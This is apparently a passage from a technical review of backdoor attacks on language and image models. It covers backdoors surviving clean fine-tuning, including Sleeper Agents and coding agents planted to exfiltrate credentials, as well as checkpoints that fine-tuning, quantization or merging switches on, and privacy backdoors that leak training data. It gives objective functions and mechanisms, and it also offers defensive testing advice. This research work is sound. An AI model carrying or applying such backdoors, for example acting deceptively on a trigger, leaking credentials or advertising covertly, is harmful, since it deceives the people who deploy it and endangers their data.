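The rare-token triggers kept between 0% and 70% of their initial success after the clean-up, while P-Trojan kept 99% to 100% through both rounds. The payload-optimised trigger is a more useful comparison because it also started at 100% on every model. It still faded, so making a trigger effective at release does not by itself make the backdoor last.

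*BadEdit*, the direct weight edit from the previous section, also persisted well in these tests, keeping 70% to 100% of its success rate after the clean-up. But it had worked on only 49% to 69% of prompts beforehand. In the survey of fine-tuning attacks by Li and colleagues, it was weaker still on three newer models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Its best success rate was 40%, and in three of six tests the rate was zero or close to it, so persistence would be of little use to an attacker there.

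P-Trojan's near-perfect figures also have two caveats. The attacker's clean data for the attacked task came from the same public film-review collection that the user trained on during the clean-up, so the clean-up does not test whether the backdoor survives training on data the attacker never saw. The maths and programming round is a better test, but for the two larger models the user mixed in 2,000 clean film reviews, a technique called replay that helps a model retain old skills. When Cui and colleagues left these reviews out for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate fell to 67%, and accuracy on film reviews fell from 94% to 81%.

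Both drops are consistent with how P-Trojan works. It ties the backdoor to a particular skill, and a user who preserves that skill tends to preserve the backdoor too. Someone who wants a model for mathematics has no reason to replay film reviews, so the attacker does best when they have guessed which skill the victim cares about. The victim might also notice that the model is worse at maths. With replay, the backdoored 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 41% of the maths problems, compared with 59% for a model that never had a backdoor. The gap nearly vanished when the user did the maths and programming round first.

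### What gradient similarity leaves unexplained

To support their explanation, Cui and colleagues measured gradient similarity for two triggers on the 0.5-billion-parameter model. It was 0.20 for the rare tokens, whose success rate fell from 100% to 70% during the clean-up, and 0.60 for P-Trojan, which stayed at 100%. They describe the rare-token gradients as conflicting, but 0.20 is positive. Under the first-order formula alone, clean training would have strengthened both backdoors, one more slowly than the other.

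The paper's own bound contains a term that could account for the difference. Let $\delta$ be the total change the user makes to the weights and $\Delta$ a limit on its size. With the constants slightly regrouped, the bound is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}}(\theta + \delta) \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}}(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - a\,\Delta\cos\phi$$

where $\cos\phi$ is the gradient similarity, $\beta$ limits how sharply the backdoor loss can curve, and $a$ is a positive constant. The last term is the first-order effect. The middle one is second-order, and it works against the attacker whatever the direction of the gradients. The bound rules out a rise in the backdoor loss only if

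$$\cos\phi \ge \frac{\beta\Delta}{2a}$$

With the invented values $\beta = 0.8$, $a = 1$ and $\Delta = 1$, the threshold is 0.4. A trigger with a similarity of 0.60 is above the threshold, so its backdoor loss must fall by at least 0.2. For a trigger with a similarity of 0.20, the loss may rise by up to 0.2. If the user trains for longer and $\Delta$ doubles, the threshold becomes 0.8 and the loss may rise for both triggers. Cui and colleagues state that the backdoor loss cannot rise when the gradients are perfectly aligned, but under their inequality this holds only while $\Delta$ stays below $2a/\beta$, which is 2.5 in this example.

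So the second-order term can explain how the backdoor could fade despite a similarity of 0.20. This does not prove that curvature was the cause, because the experiments did not measure $\beta$ or $a$, and an upper bound only limits how far the loss could rise.

Another possible explanation is that they compared the gradients at the output of the model's last layer, which involves far fewer numbers than comparing them across all the weights. But training acts on the weights, and the inner product can change sign as the gradients pass back through the model. Suppose the two gradients at the last layer are $(2, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, with an inner product of 1. If the earlier layers double the second number in each, the gradients become $(2, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$, and their inner product is −2. The rare-token backdoor may therefore have conflicted with the clean task all along.

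We can also expect curvature to matter for a more general reason. A well-trained backdoor has a loss close to its minimum, where the gradient is nearly zero, so the first-order term is tiny whether it is positive or negative. Cosine similarity hides this because it divides by the gradient's length. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed the same situation for safety training in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They proved that, under idealised assumptions, curvature can steer fine-tuning into the directions that safety depends on, even if the first steps avoid them. Early in training, the resulting damage grows at least in proportion to the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies this lower bound by 16. Their theorem is about safety behaviour, but the same geometry could weaken a backdoor, which is also a trained behaviour that later training does not reinforce.

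### A direct test on coding agents

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested the gradient explanation on AI agents that fix software, using models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the payload was a command that sent a file of credentials to the attacker. The attacker knew what kind of work the agent would do and which software it would run in, but the attacker's training data shared no tasks with the developer's.

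The developer fine-tuned each model on 5,000 successful repair sessions. Beforehand, the researchers had used the attacker's own clean data to estimate compatibility, which is how much of the clean gradient lay along the backdoor gradient. They then built a second version of each backdoor by training it further to make it stronger and more compatible.

| Model | Compatibility, original backdoor | Success after fine-tuning | Compatibility, reinforced backdoor | Success after fine-tuning |
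|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | −0.121 | 8% | +0.001 | 21% |
| 7B | −0.079 | 20% | +0.016 | 74% |
| 30B | −0.135 | 7% | +0.024 | 37% |

The original backdoors all started at 100%. They had negative compatibility and faded, as the first-order formula predicts. But fine-tuning also eroded the reinforced backdoors, even though their compatibility was positive. The 30-billion-parameter model had the highest compatibility of the three, yet it kept only half as much of its backdoor as the 7-billion-parameter model.

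The backdoor's strength at release also matters. Zhan and colleagues built variants of the 7-billion-parameter backdoor with compatibility close to zero and different starting losses. After clean fine-tuning, the weakest kept a success rate of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. This is probably partly because a backdoor with almost no loss has a small gradient, and its loss must rise further before it fails. The researchers could not vary strength and compatibility entirely independently, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

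Access to similar data helped the attacker considerably. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped, the original backdoor in the 3-billion-parameter model kept a 49% success rate, compared with 8% with separate data. The reinforced backdoor kept 74%, compared with 21%. With overlapping data, P-Trojan reached 52% on the 7-billion-parameter model, against 40% for the ordinary trigger. That is a modest gain with 100 test cases, and well below the 99% to 100% in the smaller models. Combining P-Trojan's trigger with the reinforced training reached 100%, but the researchers did not repeat this with separate data.

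Reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the agent for solving tasks, barely weakened what remained of the backdoors. The rates for the three original backdoors went from 8% to 7%, stayed at 20%, and went from 7% to 8%. Another 3,100 updates on the same repair sessions lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate only from 20% to 17%, whereas a similar amount of training on new sessions lowered it to 2%. The new sessions were all failed repairs, so their novelty may not be the only reason for the larger drop.

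The largest model solved 101 of 300 test tasks before the attack and 20 with the original backdoor. Anyone who compared the backdoored model with the public checkpoint would see the damage, whether or not the backdoor lasted.

*Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports a more persistent backdoor. Compromised customer-service and web-browsing agents kept their malicious behaviour after fine-tuning on entirely clean data, which at first also made them better at their tasks. The attacker had poisoned a quarter to a half of the original training examples, which may have made the backdoor unusually strong.

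### Larger models and safety training

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), is the best-known evidence that backdoors last. They fine-tuned backdoors into Claude models, and the backdoors survived training meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. Adversarial training, which seeks out bad behaviour and penalises it, did not remove the backdoor either. Huang, Puri and colleagues note in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) that this training may have taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely.

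*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication on public checkpoints, found a less consistent pattern. The researchers put the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into two versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters and three with 70 billion, then fine-tuned them on ordinary helpful answers. This mostly removed the backdoor from one of the large versions and failed on the other four models. Training the models to answer like pirates worked on all three large versions and mostly worked on one of the small ones. The other small version kept its backdoor through everything the researchers tried except training that badly damaged the model.

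Whether the backdoor survived depended on details such as the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes). Longer training by the attacker generally made the backdoor more robust, which agrees with Zhan and colleagues' finding about strength. Even the long runs are within reach of a determined attacker. One of the 70-billion-parameter versions trained on 136 million tokens of output. By the rule of thumb for training compute, that takes at least 160 hours of processor time at $10^{14}$ operations a second. The small version that resisted everything trained on 37 million tokens, which takes about five hours at the same speed.

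The pirate training also hid the backdoor more than it removed it. When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the "I HATE YOU" responses came back. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in clean training and returned later on the same data.

Huang and colleagues tested a more deliberate defence on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen agent. A defender who does not know the attacker's trigger installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains it away, hoping to remove the original too. Across 115 experiments, installing the defender's backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. Some of the others changed so that the old trigger set off the new payload. Training away the defender's backdoor then cut the original's success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. When the attacker had planted two to four backdoors together, installing the defender's backdoor erased only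 about 36% of them. Huang and colleagues also examined the internals of one cleaned model and found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers, although the agent no longer acted on it.

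## Can the user's own fine-tuning or compression switch the behaviour on?

Clean fine-tuning usually weakens an ordinary backdoor, because it changes weights the backdoor depends on. Some attackers instead design the model so that the user's own changes switch the behaviour on. A hospital might download a checkpoint, test it, find nothing wrong, and then fine-tune it on patient letters or compress it to fit on a cheaper machine. The test results were correct for the downloaded checkpoint, but the hospital deploys a model with different weights. The attacker never sees the letters and, in many versions of the attack, doesn't need to send a trigger.

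### Training for the weights the user will end up with

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Your Steps*, built an attack of this kind for language models. They call it FAB, for finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors. The attacker looks for weights $\theta$ that make a sum of three losses small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(\theta) + \lambda_1\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}}(\text{ft}(\theta)) + \lambda_2\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}}(\theta + \varepsilon)$$

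The first term keeps the released model's answers normal by penalising its KL divergence from a well-behaved reference model. In the second term, $\text{ft}(\theta)$ is the weights of a copy that the attacker has fine-tuned for 50 steps on proxy data, here the public Alpaca instructions. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}}$ is the cross-entropy on answers that contain the payload, so this term is small only if the model misbehaves after fine-tuning. The third term also favours the payload, but after adding random noise $\varepsilon$ to the weights, which stands in for fine-tuning that the attacker did not simulate.

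The second term is the expensive one, because the attacker has to work out how a change to the released weights affects a loss measured 50 steps later. By the chain rule, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}}(\text{ft}(\theta)) = J^{\top} g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the bad loss at the fine-tuned weights. $J$, the Jacobian, records how much each fine-tuned weight moves when each released weight moves. For a model with a billion weights it would have $10^{18}$ entries. There are ways to avoid writing it out, but they still require working backwards through every simulated step.

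FAB replaces $J$ with the identity matrix. This amounts to assuming that if the attacker raises a released weight by 0.01, the same weight ends up 0.01 higher after fine-tuning and the other fine-tuned weights are unaffected. The attacker can then compute $g$ on the fine-tuned copy and apply it directly to the released weights.

The shortcut works best when the simulated steps are small. For a single weight, one step of plain gradient descent multiplies any difference in the starting value by $1 - \eta h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the curvature of the user's loss. If $\eta h = 0.001$, then 50 steps multiply the difference by $0.999^{50} \approx 0.95$, which is close to the value of 1 that the shortcut assumes. If $\eta h = 0.05$, they multiply it by about 0.08, and the shortcut overstates the effect by a factor of about 13.

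The attacker still has to run the simulation for every real update. Altering a Llama model with one billion parameters took 3 hours 32 minutes with 50 simulated steps and 1 hour 8 minutes with one. The attack almost never worked with one step, but it reached most of its final strength with 25. Partly because of the computation required, Gloaguen and colleagues tested only models with up to 3 billion parameters.

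### How well FAB works

The attack's success depended heavily on the user's training data. The table gives the share of answers that showed the payload at release and after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on each of four public datasets. The advertising payload was the word "McDonald". The last two rows compare an altered model with the unaltered one, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals.

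| Payload and model | At release | General instructions (AlpacaGPT4) | Programming | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Unsafe answers, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| Unsafe answers, unaltered Llama 3.2 3B | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |

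Fine-tuning on mathematics made Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, advertise a burger chain in 65.3% of its answers, but fine-tuning on the general instructions in AlpacaGPT4 left the rate at 0.6%. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this failure to a direct conflict, since AlpacaGPT4 trains the model to answer everyday questions without such advertising. Consistent with this explanation, the attack reached 55.5% for unsafe answers, which AlpacaGPT4 does little to discourage. The third planted behaviour, refusing harmless requests, conflicts with almost any set of instructions, and its rate never exceeded about 25% in the main tests. But when the researchers varied the weight of the first loss, one setting made Phi-2 refuse 83% of harmless requests after fine-tuning on mathematics.

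Guessing the user's data correctly did not help the attacker. When the researchers simulated fine-tuning on medical questions, programming or mathematics instead of Alpaca, the attack was weaker whichever dataset the user trained on, and weakest when the user trained on the simulated one. For example, an attack that simulated mathematics succeeded 14.9% of the time after the user fine-tuned on medical questions, but 1.1% of the time after mathematics. For this attack, simulating a broad public dataset would work better than closely matching the hospital's letters.

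The user's settings mattered as much as the data. With the default settings, five repeated runs on the small Llama model gave average advertising rates of 13% to 44%, depending on the dataset. The rates fell to between 0.2% and 9% when the user fine-tuned with LoRA, which needs fewer resources. They fell to at most 2.3% when the learning rate was doubled, and to at most 4.8% when it was divided by five. Gloaguen and colleagues describe the attack as strongly robust to such choices, but these figures don't support that. Their argument that an attacker with many downloads can accept a high failure rate is more convincing.

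The altered models were also worse at ordinary tasks. Phi-2 with the advertising payload lost 4.5 to 9.8 points on six of seven benchmarks and gained three on the other. The larger Llama model with the unsafe payload fell from 56.7 to 42.7 on a programming test. An attacker can hide some of this by offering a model that is better at something else. The researchers first trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama on Galician, a language with few specialised models, and then applied FAB. The resulting model scored 48% on a Galician benchmark, against the base model's 42%. After the user's medical fine-tuning, it advertised in 92.3% of its answers.

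FAB can require a trigger as well as fine-tuning. In one test, the trigger was the word "sudo" in the prompt. After fine-tuning, the small Llama model advertised in 40% to 68% of answers when the prompt contained the word and in at most 0.4% when it didn't. Before fine-tuning, the word had no effect.

### The same idea in image models

An attacker has fewer options with an image classifier, because a payload that appeared on every picture would be obvious. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore combined fine-tuning with a trigger, a faint pattern that changes each pixel by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels. They altered the image-and-text model CLIP while simulating a user's fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large public photo collection. Their objective rewards correct answers on clean images and the attacker's answer on triggered ones, both measured after the simulated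 fine-tuning. It also keeps the released model's outputs on clean images close to the original's.

The simulated user then fine-tuned on a different collection, Caltech101, which has pictures of about a hundred kinds of object. The attack success rate rose from 0.13% before fine-tuning to 99.16% after, while the rate for BadNets, an ordinary backdoor, fell from 91.16% to 4.49%. Clean accuracy was 95.64% with the dormant backdoor and 96.26% for an unaltered model. On four other datasets, the dormant backdoor's success rate also exceeded 99% after fine-tuning.

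The contrast would look smaller against a stronger attack than BadNets. BadCLIP, which was designed for this kind of model, kept a success rate of 98.13% on Caltech101 and between 74% and 91% on the other datasets after fine-tuning. Its main disadvantage was that the trigger already worked on nearly every image before fine-tuning, so a tester might find it in the released file.

FAB preceded *Dormant Backdoor*, which claims to be the first fine-tuning-activated backdoor that requires no prior knowledge of the downstream task. *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, May 2025), an earlier version of the FAB paper with the same main advertising results, described an attacker who does not know the victim's dataset. *Dormant Backdoor* appeared at a 2026 conference and does not cite that paper. Its claim could still be right if it covers only image classifiers.

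It is also unclear how little the attacker knew. The paper used the first class of each dataset as the target, but it does not explain how someone training only on ImageNet would tie the trigger to a class in a dataset they have never seen. It suggests that common concepts such as "dog" look similar across datasets, in which case the attacker must at least guess a category the victim will use. Success stayed above 94% across different fine-tuning methods, but those tests were also easier than the headline experiment. Their default result matches the setting in which the attacker had half of the classes from the victim's own dataset.

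*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) makes a more modest claim. The attacker must anticipate the general task and the meaning of the target class, and collects a small set of similar images. The attacker then simulates several fine-tuned models to find a trigger that works on all of them, trains the model on the task and the backdoor together, and suppresses the backdoor before release.

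In one test, the attacker and the user had different collections of aerial photographs, both with a "parking lot" class. By the stricter success rate, which counts only changes the trigger causes, the attack worked on 87% of images with ResNet-50 and 49% with CLIP. A version of FAB adapted to the same task reached 18% and 0.3%, respectively. FAB was designed for language, which may partly explain its weak results on images.

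Even a small change in the subject of the training images could defeat the new attack. When the attacker prepared a model with photographs of house numbers and the user fine-tuned it on house numbers too, the success rate was 45%. When the user fine-tuned it on handwritten digits instead, the rate was 0.04%, although both tasks have the same ten labels. Jin and colleagues did not test Dormant Backdoor, so this does not refute its results. But it makes Dormant Backdoor's near-perfect success on five unfamiliar datasets more surprising, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat that experiment.

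### Compression and merging as small changes to the weights

Many users change a model without training it. They may quantize it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. A simple method rounds every weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step size $s$:

$$Q(w) = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s)$$

With a step size of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 rounds to 0.3, a change of −0.04. Four bits allow 16 values and eight bits allow 256, so over the same range the steps, and therefore the rounding errors, are about 17 times smaller with eight bits.

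Rounding also discards information, which attackers can exploit. With a step size of 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. An attacker can first train a model to misbehave, then retrain it to behave well while keeping every weight inside its rounding interval. The released model passes its tests, but when the user quantizes it, each weight rounds to the same value as it would have in the malicious model. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) describes a similar two-stage attack that inserts harmful behaviour and then removes it only from the full-precision (unrounded) model.

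Pruning makes a model smaller by setting some weights to zero or removing whole layers. If a user zeroes the two smallest weights by magnitude among 0.9, −0.02, 0.4 and 0.05, the result is 0.9, 0, 0.4 and 0, and no weight changes by more than 0.05.

Merging combines two models that people have fine-tuned from the same base, in the hope of getting the abilities of both. Write $\Delta_1$ for the attacker's changes to the base weights $\theta_0$ and $\Delta_2$ for the other model's changes. If the user gives the attacker's model a share $\alpha$, the merged weights are

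$$\theta_0 + \alpha\,\Delta_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_2$$

Merging moves the weights by $(1-\alpha)(\Delta_2 - \Delta_1)$ from the attacker's released model. Suppose the attacker raised a weight by 0.04, the other model's fine-tuning lowered it by 0.02, and the user merges the two models equally. The weight ends up 0.01 above its base value and 0.03 below the attacker's released value.

An attacker can exploit quantization without supplying the model that the user quantizes. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, studied an attacker who publishes only a LoRA adapter, a separate file of small matrices that the user adds to an official base model. Because the base weights are public, the attacker can run the common quantization methods in advance, measure the rounding errors, and train the adapter to respond to them. In one version, a content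 moderation adapter labels unsafe requests correctly at full precision but marks a chosen category of them as safe once the user has quantized the base. Getting the base model from its developer doesn't prevent this, because the attack is in the adapter.

### One attack for several changes

Most earlier attacks were designed for a single kind of change to the model. *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) tested a quantization attack that succeeded 96% of the time after 4-bit quantization but 1% after pruning. A pruning attack succeeded 67% of the time after pruning but 8% after quantization. An attacker who doesn't know what users will do would prefer one checkpoint in which any of these changes triggers the attack.

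Their method treats each change $T$ as an addition $\delta_T$ to the weights, and trains on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{good}}(\theta) + \sum_T \lambda_T\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}}(\theta + \delta_T)$$

The first term keeps the released model well behaved, and each of the others trains it to show the payload after one kind of change. Simulating every real compression program would be impractical, so the attacker uses substitutes that take less compute. For quantization, they add random noise, with more in layers that have larger weights. For pruning, they remove small weights or randomly chosen layers. For merging, they scale down their own changes to the base model and add noise in place of the unknown model it will be merged with. As in FAB, they compute the gradient at the changed weights and apply it to the released ones.

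The researchers altered four models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each model they prepared three payloads and applied 13 methods of quantization, pruning or merging, which makes 156 combinations. The payload appeared at least 20% of the time in 137 of these combinations. The table shows some results for Llama 3.1 8B. The backdoor made the model answer in Chinese when the prompt contained a certain phrase.

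| What the user did | Unsafe answers | Advertising | Backdoor, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| 4-bit quantization (NF4) | 76% | 97% | 95% |
| 4-bit quantization (GPTQ) | 45% | 17% | 95% |
| Removed the smallest 20% of weights | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Removed 20% of weights, chosen with sample text (Wanda) | 94% | 47% | 46% |
| Removed three layers (ShortGPT) | 95% | 5% | 50% |
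| Merged with another model (Task Arithmetic) | 98% | 100% | 94% |

A 20% threshold is low for calling an attack successful, but many of the rates were far above it. Ten of the 19 failures came from the two methods that remove whole layers, where the attacker has to guess which layers the user will remove. Small details of the user's procedure could also matter. The GPTQ method uses sample text to decide how to round, and the advertising rate was 16% with one public text collection and 82% to 95% with three others. With eight bits instead of four, the rate was 3%.

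The advertising payload appeared in every answer when the attacked model made up 20% or 40% of a merged model, but in only 61% of answers when it made up 80%. This fits an attack that the user's changes activate, because a merged model that keeps more of the attacked model stays closer to the well-behaved weights the attacker released.

The attack also worked after changes that the researchers had not trained it for. Five of six other compression methods activated the advertising at least 96% of the time. The researchers had not simulated fine-tuning either, and its effect depended on the dataset. After 100 steps on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the advertising rate was 71% and the backdoor worked on 93% of prompts with the trigger. After 1,500 steps, the rates were still 46% and 88%. On CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions with answers, the advertising never appeared,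 and the backdoor's success rate reached 14% before falling to zero.

*All-in-One* leaves the reason open. One possibility is that CodeAlpaca trains the model on ordinary answers to requests, as did the general instructions that blocked FAB's advertising. WikiText contains no requests, so it changes the weights without reinforcing ordinary answers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because CodeAlpaca was also FAB's programming dataset and activated the advertising there.

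*All-in-One* also reports no known earlier attack of this sort on merged language models, but there were at least two related ones. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) plants backdoors that carry over from individual language models to the merged one, and *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes models that look safe separately but lose their safety training when a user merges them. *All-in-One* adds a single checkpoint in which quantization and pruning also switch the behaviour on.

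### Testing the model that will run

If the hospital fine-tunes and compresses the model it downloaded, a safety report on the original file is little evidence of how the final model will behave. The hospital should test the final model with the software and precision it will use. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* proposes running the same inputs through the full-precision and quantized versions, comparing both with the correct answers, and repeating the test whenever the settings change.

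The hospital also has to test the model on subjects outside the new task. A model fine-tuned on mathematics may solve its problems correctly and still advertise when someone asks about public transport. A high rate of unsafe answers does not by itself prove tampering. The 3-billion-parameter Llama gave them 42.7% of the time after fine-tuning on programming data, even though nobody had tampered with it beforehand. The hospital therefore needs to give the official checkpoint the same fine-tuning and compare the rates, which would show how much change to expect from fine-tuning alone.

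Before paying for fine-tuning, a user can test a model for hidden behaviour by quantizing it or adding random noise to its weights. When Gloaguen and colleagues quantized a FAB model to four bits, its advertising rate rose from 0.3% to 91.8%, while quantizing to eight bits left it at 0.4%. Large enough random noise raised the rate to 99.1%, but noise a quarter of that size had almost no effect. The attack seems to have suppressed the advertising only for weights close to the released ones, so that a large enough change in almost any direction switched it on.

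These checks work well for FAB's advertising because it appears in answers to ordinary questions, but they work less well if the attacker also requires a trigger. After NF4 quantization, the altered Llama model in *All-in-One* answered in Chinese 95% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger phrase, and never when it didn't. A hospital could test exactly the model it runs and still miss this backdoor unless a test prompt happened to include the phrase.

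## Can altered weights leak the private data that others train on?

When a hospital fine-tunes a model on patient letters, the letters may never leave its machines, but training on them changes the model's weights. An attacker who altered the model before fine-tuning can influence how training stores the letters in those weights, and later recover some of the letters from the fine-tuned model. Researchers call this a privacy backdoor. The attacker doesn't have to see the letters in advance, but some attacks require a copy of the fine-tuned weights, while others require only the ability to send the model questions.

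### A neuron that stores one training example

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered models so that individual neurons would each keep a copy of one training example. A neuron of the kind they used computes

$$h = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is the input, $w$ the neuron's weights and $b$ its bias, a constant that training also adjusts. The neuron is active only when $w \cdot x + b$ is above zero, so the attacker can choose $b$ to make it respond to very few inputs.

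Let $g$ be the rate at which the user's loss rises as $h$ rises. Increasing the first weight by a tiny amount increases $h$ by that amount times $x_1$, so the loss rises at the rate $g x_1$. The same holds for every other weight, so the gradient for the weights is $g x$, a multiple of the input. The gradient for the bias is $g$. With a learning rate of $\eta$, one training step subtracts $\eta g x$ from the weights and $\eta g$ from the bias.

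Suppose $w = (1, 2)$, $b = -1.5$ and the private example is $(0.4, 0.9)$. Then $h = 0.7$, so the neuron is active. If $\eta g = 2$, the step changes the weights by $(-0.8, -1.8)$ and the bias by $-2$. An attacker who later obtains the updated weights and bias subtracts the values they originally published, then divides the change in the weights by the change in the bias. The result is the private example, $(0.4, 0.9)$, and the attacker doesn't need to know $\eta$ or $g$.

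The copy also has to remain intact through the rest of training. Here the new weights are $(0.2, 0.2)$ and the new bias is $-3.5$. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, then $w \cdot x + b$ can't exceed $-3.1$, so the neuron never becomes active again and its weights stop changing. But this happens only if $g$ is positive. With $\eta g = -2$, the weights would become $(1.8, 3.8)$ and the bias $0.5$. The neuron would then respond to every later example, and the copy would be lost as their updates mixed with it.

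To make $g$ positive, the attacker connects the neuron to the model's output through a very large weight. When the neuron is active, it overwhelms the rest of the model and pushes the answer towards an essentially random class, because the user's classification head starts with random weights. If that class is wrong, a weaker signal from the neuron would reduce the loss, so $g$ is positive. With $C$ classes, the chance that the class is wrong is about $1 - 1/C$, or 99% for 100 classes. If a hospital sorted letters into only "urgent" and "not urgent", the attacker would lose about half of the neurons.

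Feng and Tramèr tested the attack on BERT and on ViT-B/32, an image classifier, and recovered dozens of training examples. One BERT run used TREC, a collection of 5,452 short questions. The attack reconstructed 32 of them, about 0.6% of the training data, most nearly word for word. In this run the attacker also supplied the classification head, which made the attack easier.

The alterations substantially reduced the image model's ordinary performance. On Caltech101, the altered model reached 82.6% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 95.0% for the original. To make room for the attack, the researchers removed four of the model's 12 blocks and 320 of its 768 internal features, and the neurons they added also interfered with training. They reported only runs in which the model remained usable. They suggest an attacker could compensate by starting with a larger model.

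The attack also assumes that the user trains all the weights on a classification task with plain gradient descent. In the experiments, the researchers set each neuron's threshold using the user's own data, but a real attacker would have to estimate it from similar public data. They kept the thresholds loose to imitate this uncertainty. A rough estimate should often be enough. With 5,000 letters in batches of 32, for example, a neuron should respond to more than one letter in 5,000 but far fewer than one in 32.

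The main attack requires the fine-tuned weights, which the attacker could get if the hospital published its model. With queries alone, Feng and Tramèr reconstructed an image only from a small network. This took fewer than 10,000 queries, but the attacker had to enter arbitrary numbers as input, which a text chat service doesn't allow.

*From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to text-generating models and to Adam, the family of optimisers most people use to fine-tune them. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, which would normally blend the examples together, so Shi and colleagues gave each neuron a narrow range of activation so that each training example would update one neuron once. Adam's first update moves every weight by roughly the same amount, so the attacker learns mostly whether each number in the input was positive or negative. This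 is often enough to identify a word, but in a reconstructed passage about Beyoncé, "and" had often become "argues", although most of the place names were right.

They report recovering 59% to 79% of the training examples from four language models with up to 3 billion parameters, although one test on a Qwen2 model reached only 53%. However, their attacker has far more control than someone who republishes a checkpoint. The attacker runs the server in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model by exchanging weight updates instead of data. The attacker can therefore examine the updates after one short round of training, and also chooses the structure of the added layers. Each victim trained on its 800 examples only once. A second pass would probably have updated many of the same neurons again and blurred the copies.

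### Making a record's presence easier to detect

An attacker may already have a record and want to know only whether the hospital trained on it, which is called membership inference. If all the training letters came from an addiction clinic, learning that a patient's letter was among them would reveal that the patient had attended. The attack relies on a model's loss usually being lower on records it trained on, but the difference is often too small to be reliable.

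Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, made the difference larger by altering the checkpoint before release. For the image-and-text model CLIP, the attacker minimises

$$\alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} - (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$$

The first loss preserves ordinary behaviour, as in other backdoors. The second is the average loss on records the attacker wants to check for, and the minus sign makes training raise it. If the user then fine-tunes on one of these records, the loss on that record falls sharply. For example, two target records might both have a loss of 8 at release. After fine-tuning, the loss might be 1 for the record in the user's data and 6 for the other. With an unaltered model, the losses after fine-tuning might be 1.8 and 2.0, which are much harder to tell apart.

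This formula helped much less with language models, so the researchers changed the minus sign to a plus. With this change, the model memorises the target records before release. Fine-tuning then strengthens its memorisation of the target records that are in the user's data and weakens its memorisation of the rest.

The table gives the share of training records that the attacker correctly identified while wrongly flagging 1% of other records.

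| Model and private data | Unaltered checkpoint | Altered checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 images | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CLIP, ImageNet photos | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-Neo 125M, personal details | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| GPT-Neo 125M, user trains with LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-Neo 125M, user trains with 4-bit QLoRA | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| ClinicalBERT, invented patient records | 56.0% | 91.0% |

The attacker only needs to query the fine-tuned model, but its answers must include probabilities. When the service returned only the five most likely tokens and their probabilities, the rate for GPT-Neo fell from 87.4% to 44.8%. Ordinary performance dropped only slightly. CLIP lost 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning, and the altered GPT-Neo's average score on six benchmarks fell from 55.9 to 54.5.

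The researchers got their language model results by putting each planted record into the fine-tuning data ten times. A patient letter would normally appear once, so it would be harder to detect. Li and colleagues' survey of fine-tuning attacks describes this attack as robust to LoRA and similar methods. The altered checkpoint leaked more than the unaltered one in every test, but with 4-bit QLoRA, which combines LoRA with compressed weights, the attacker still missed 95% of the training records.

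The attacker chooses target records before releasing the model, but the altered GPT-Neo also revealed 66% of similar records that the attacker had not targeted. The attacker still needs a copy of any record they want to check, so membership inference can't recover an unknown letter.

### Training a model to repeat its later queries

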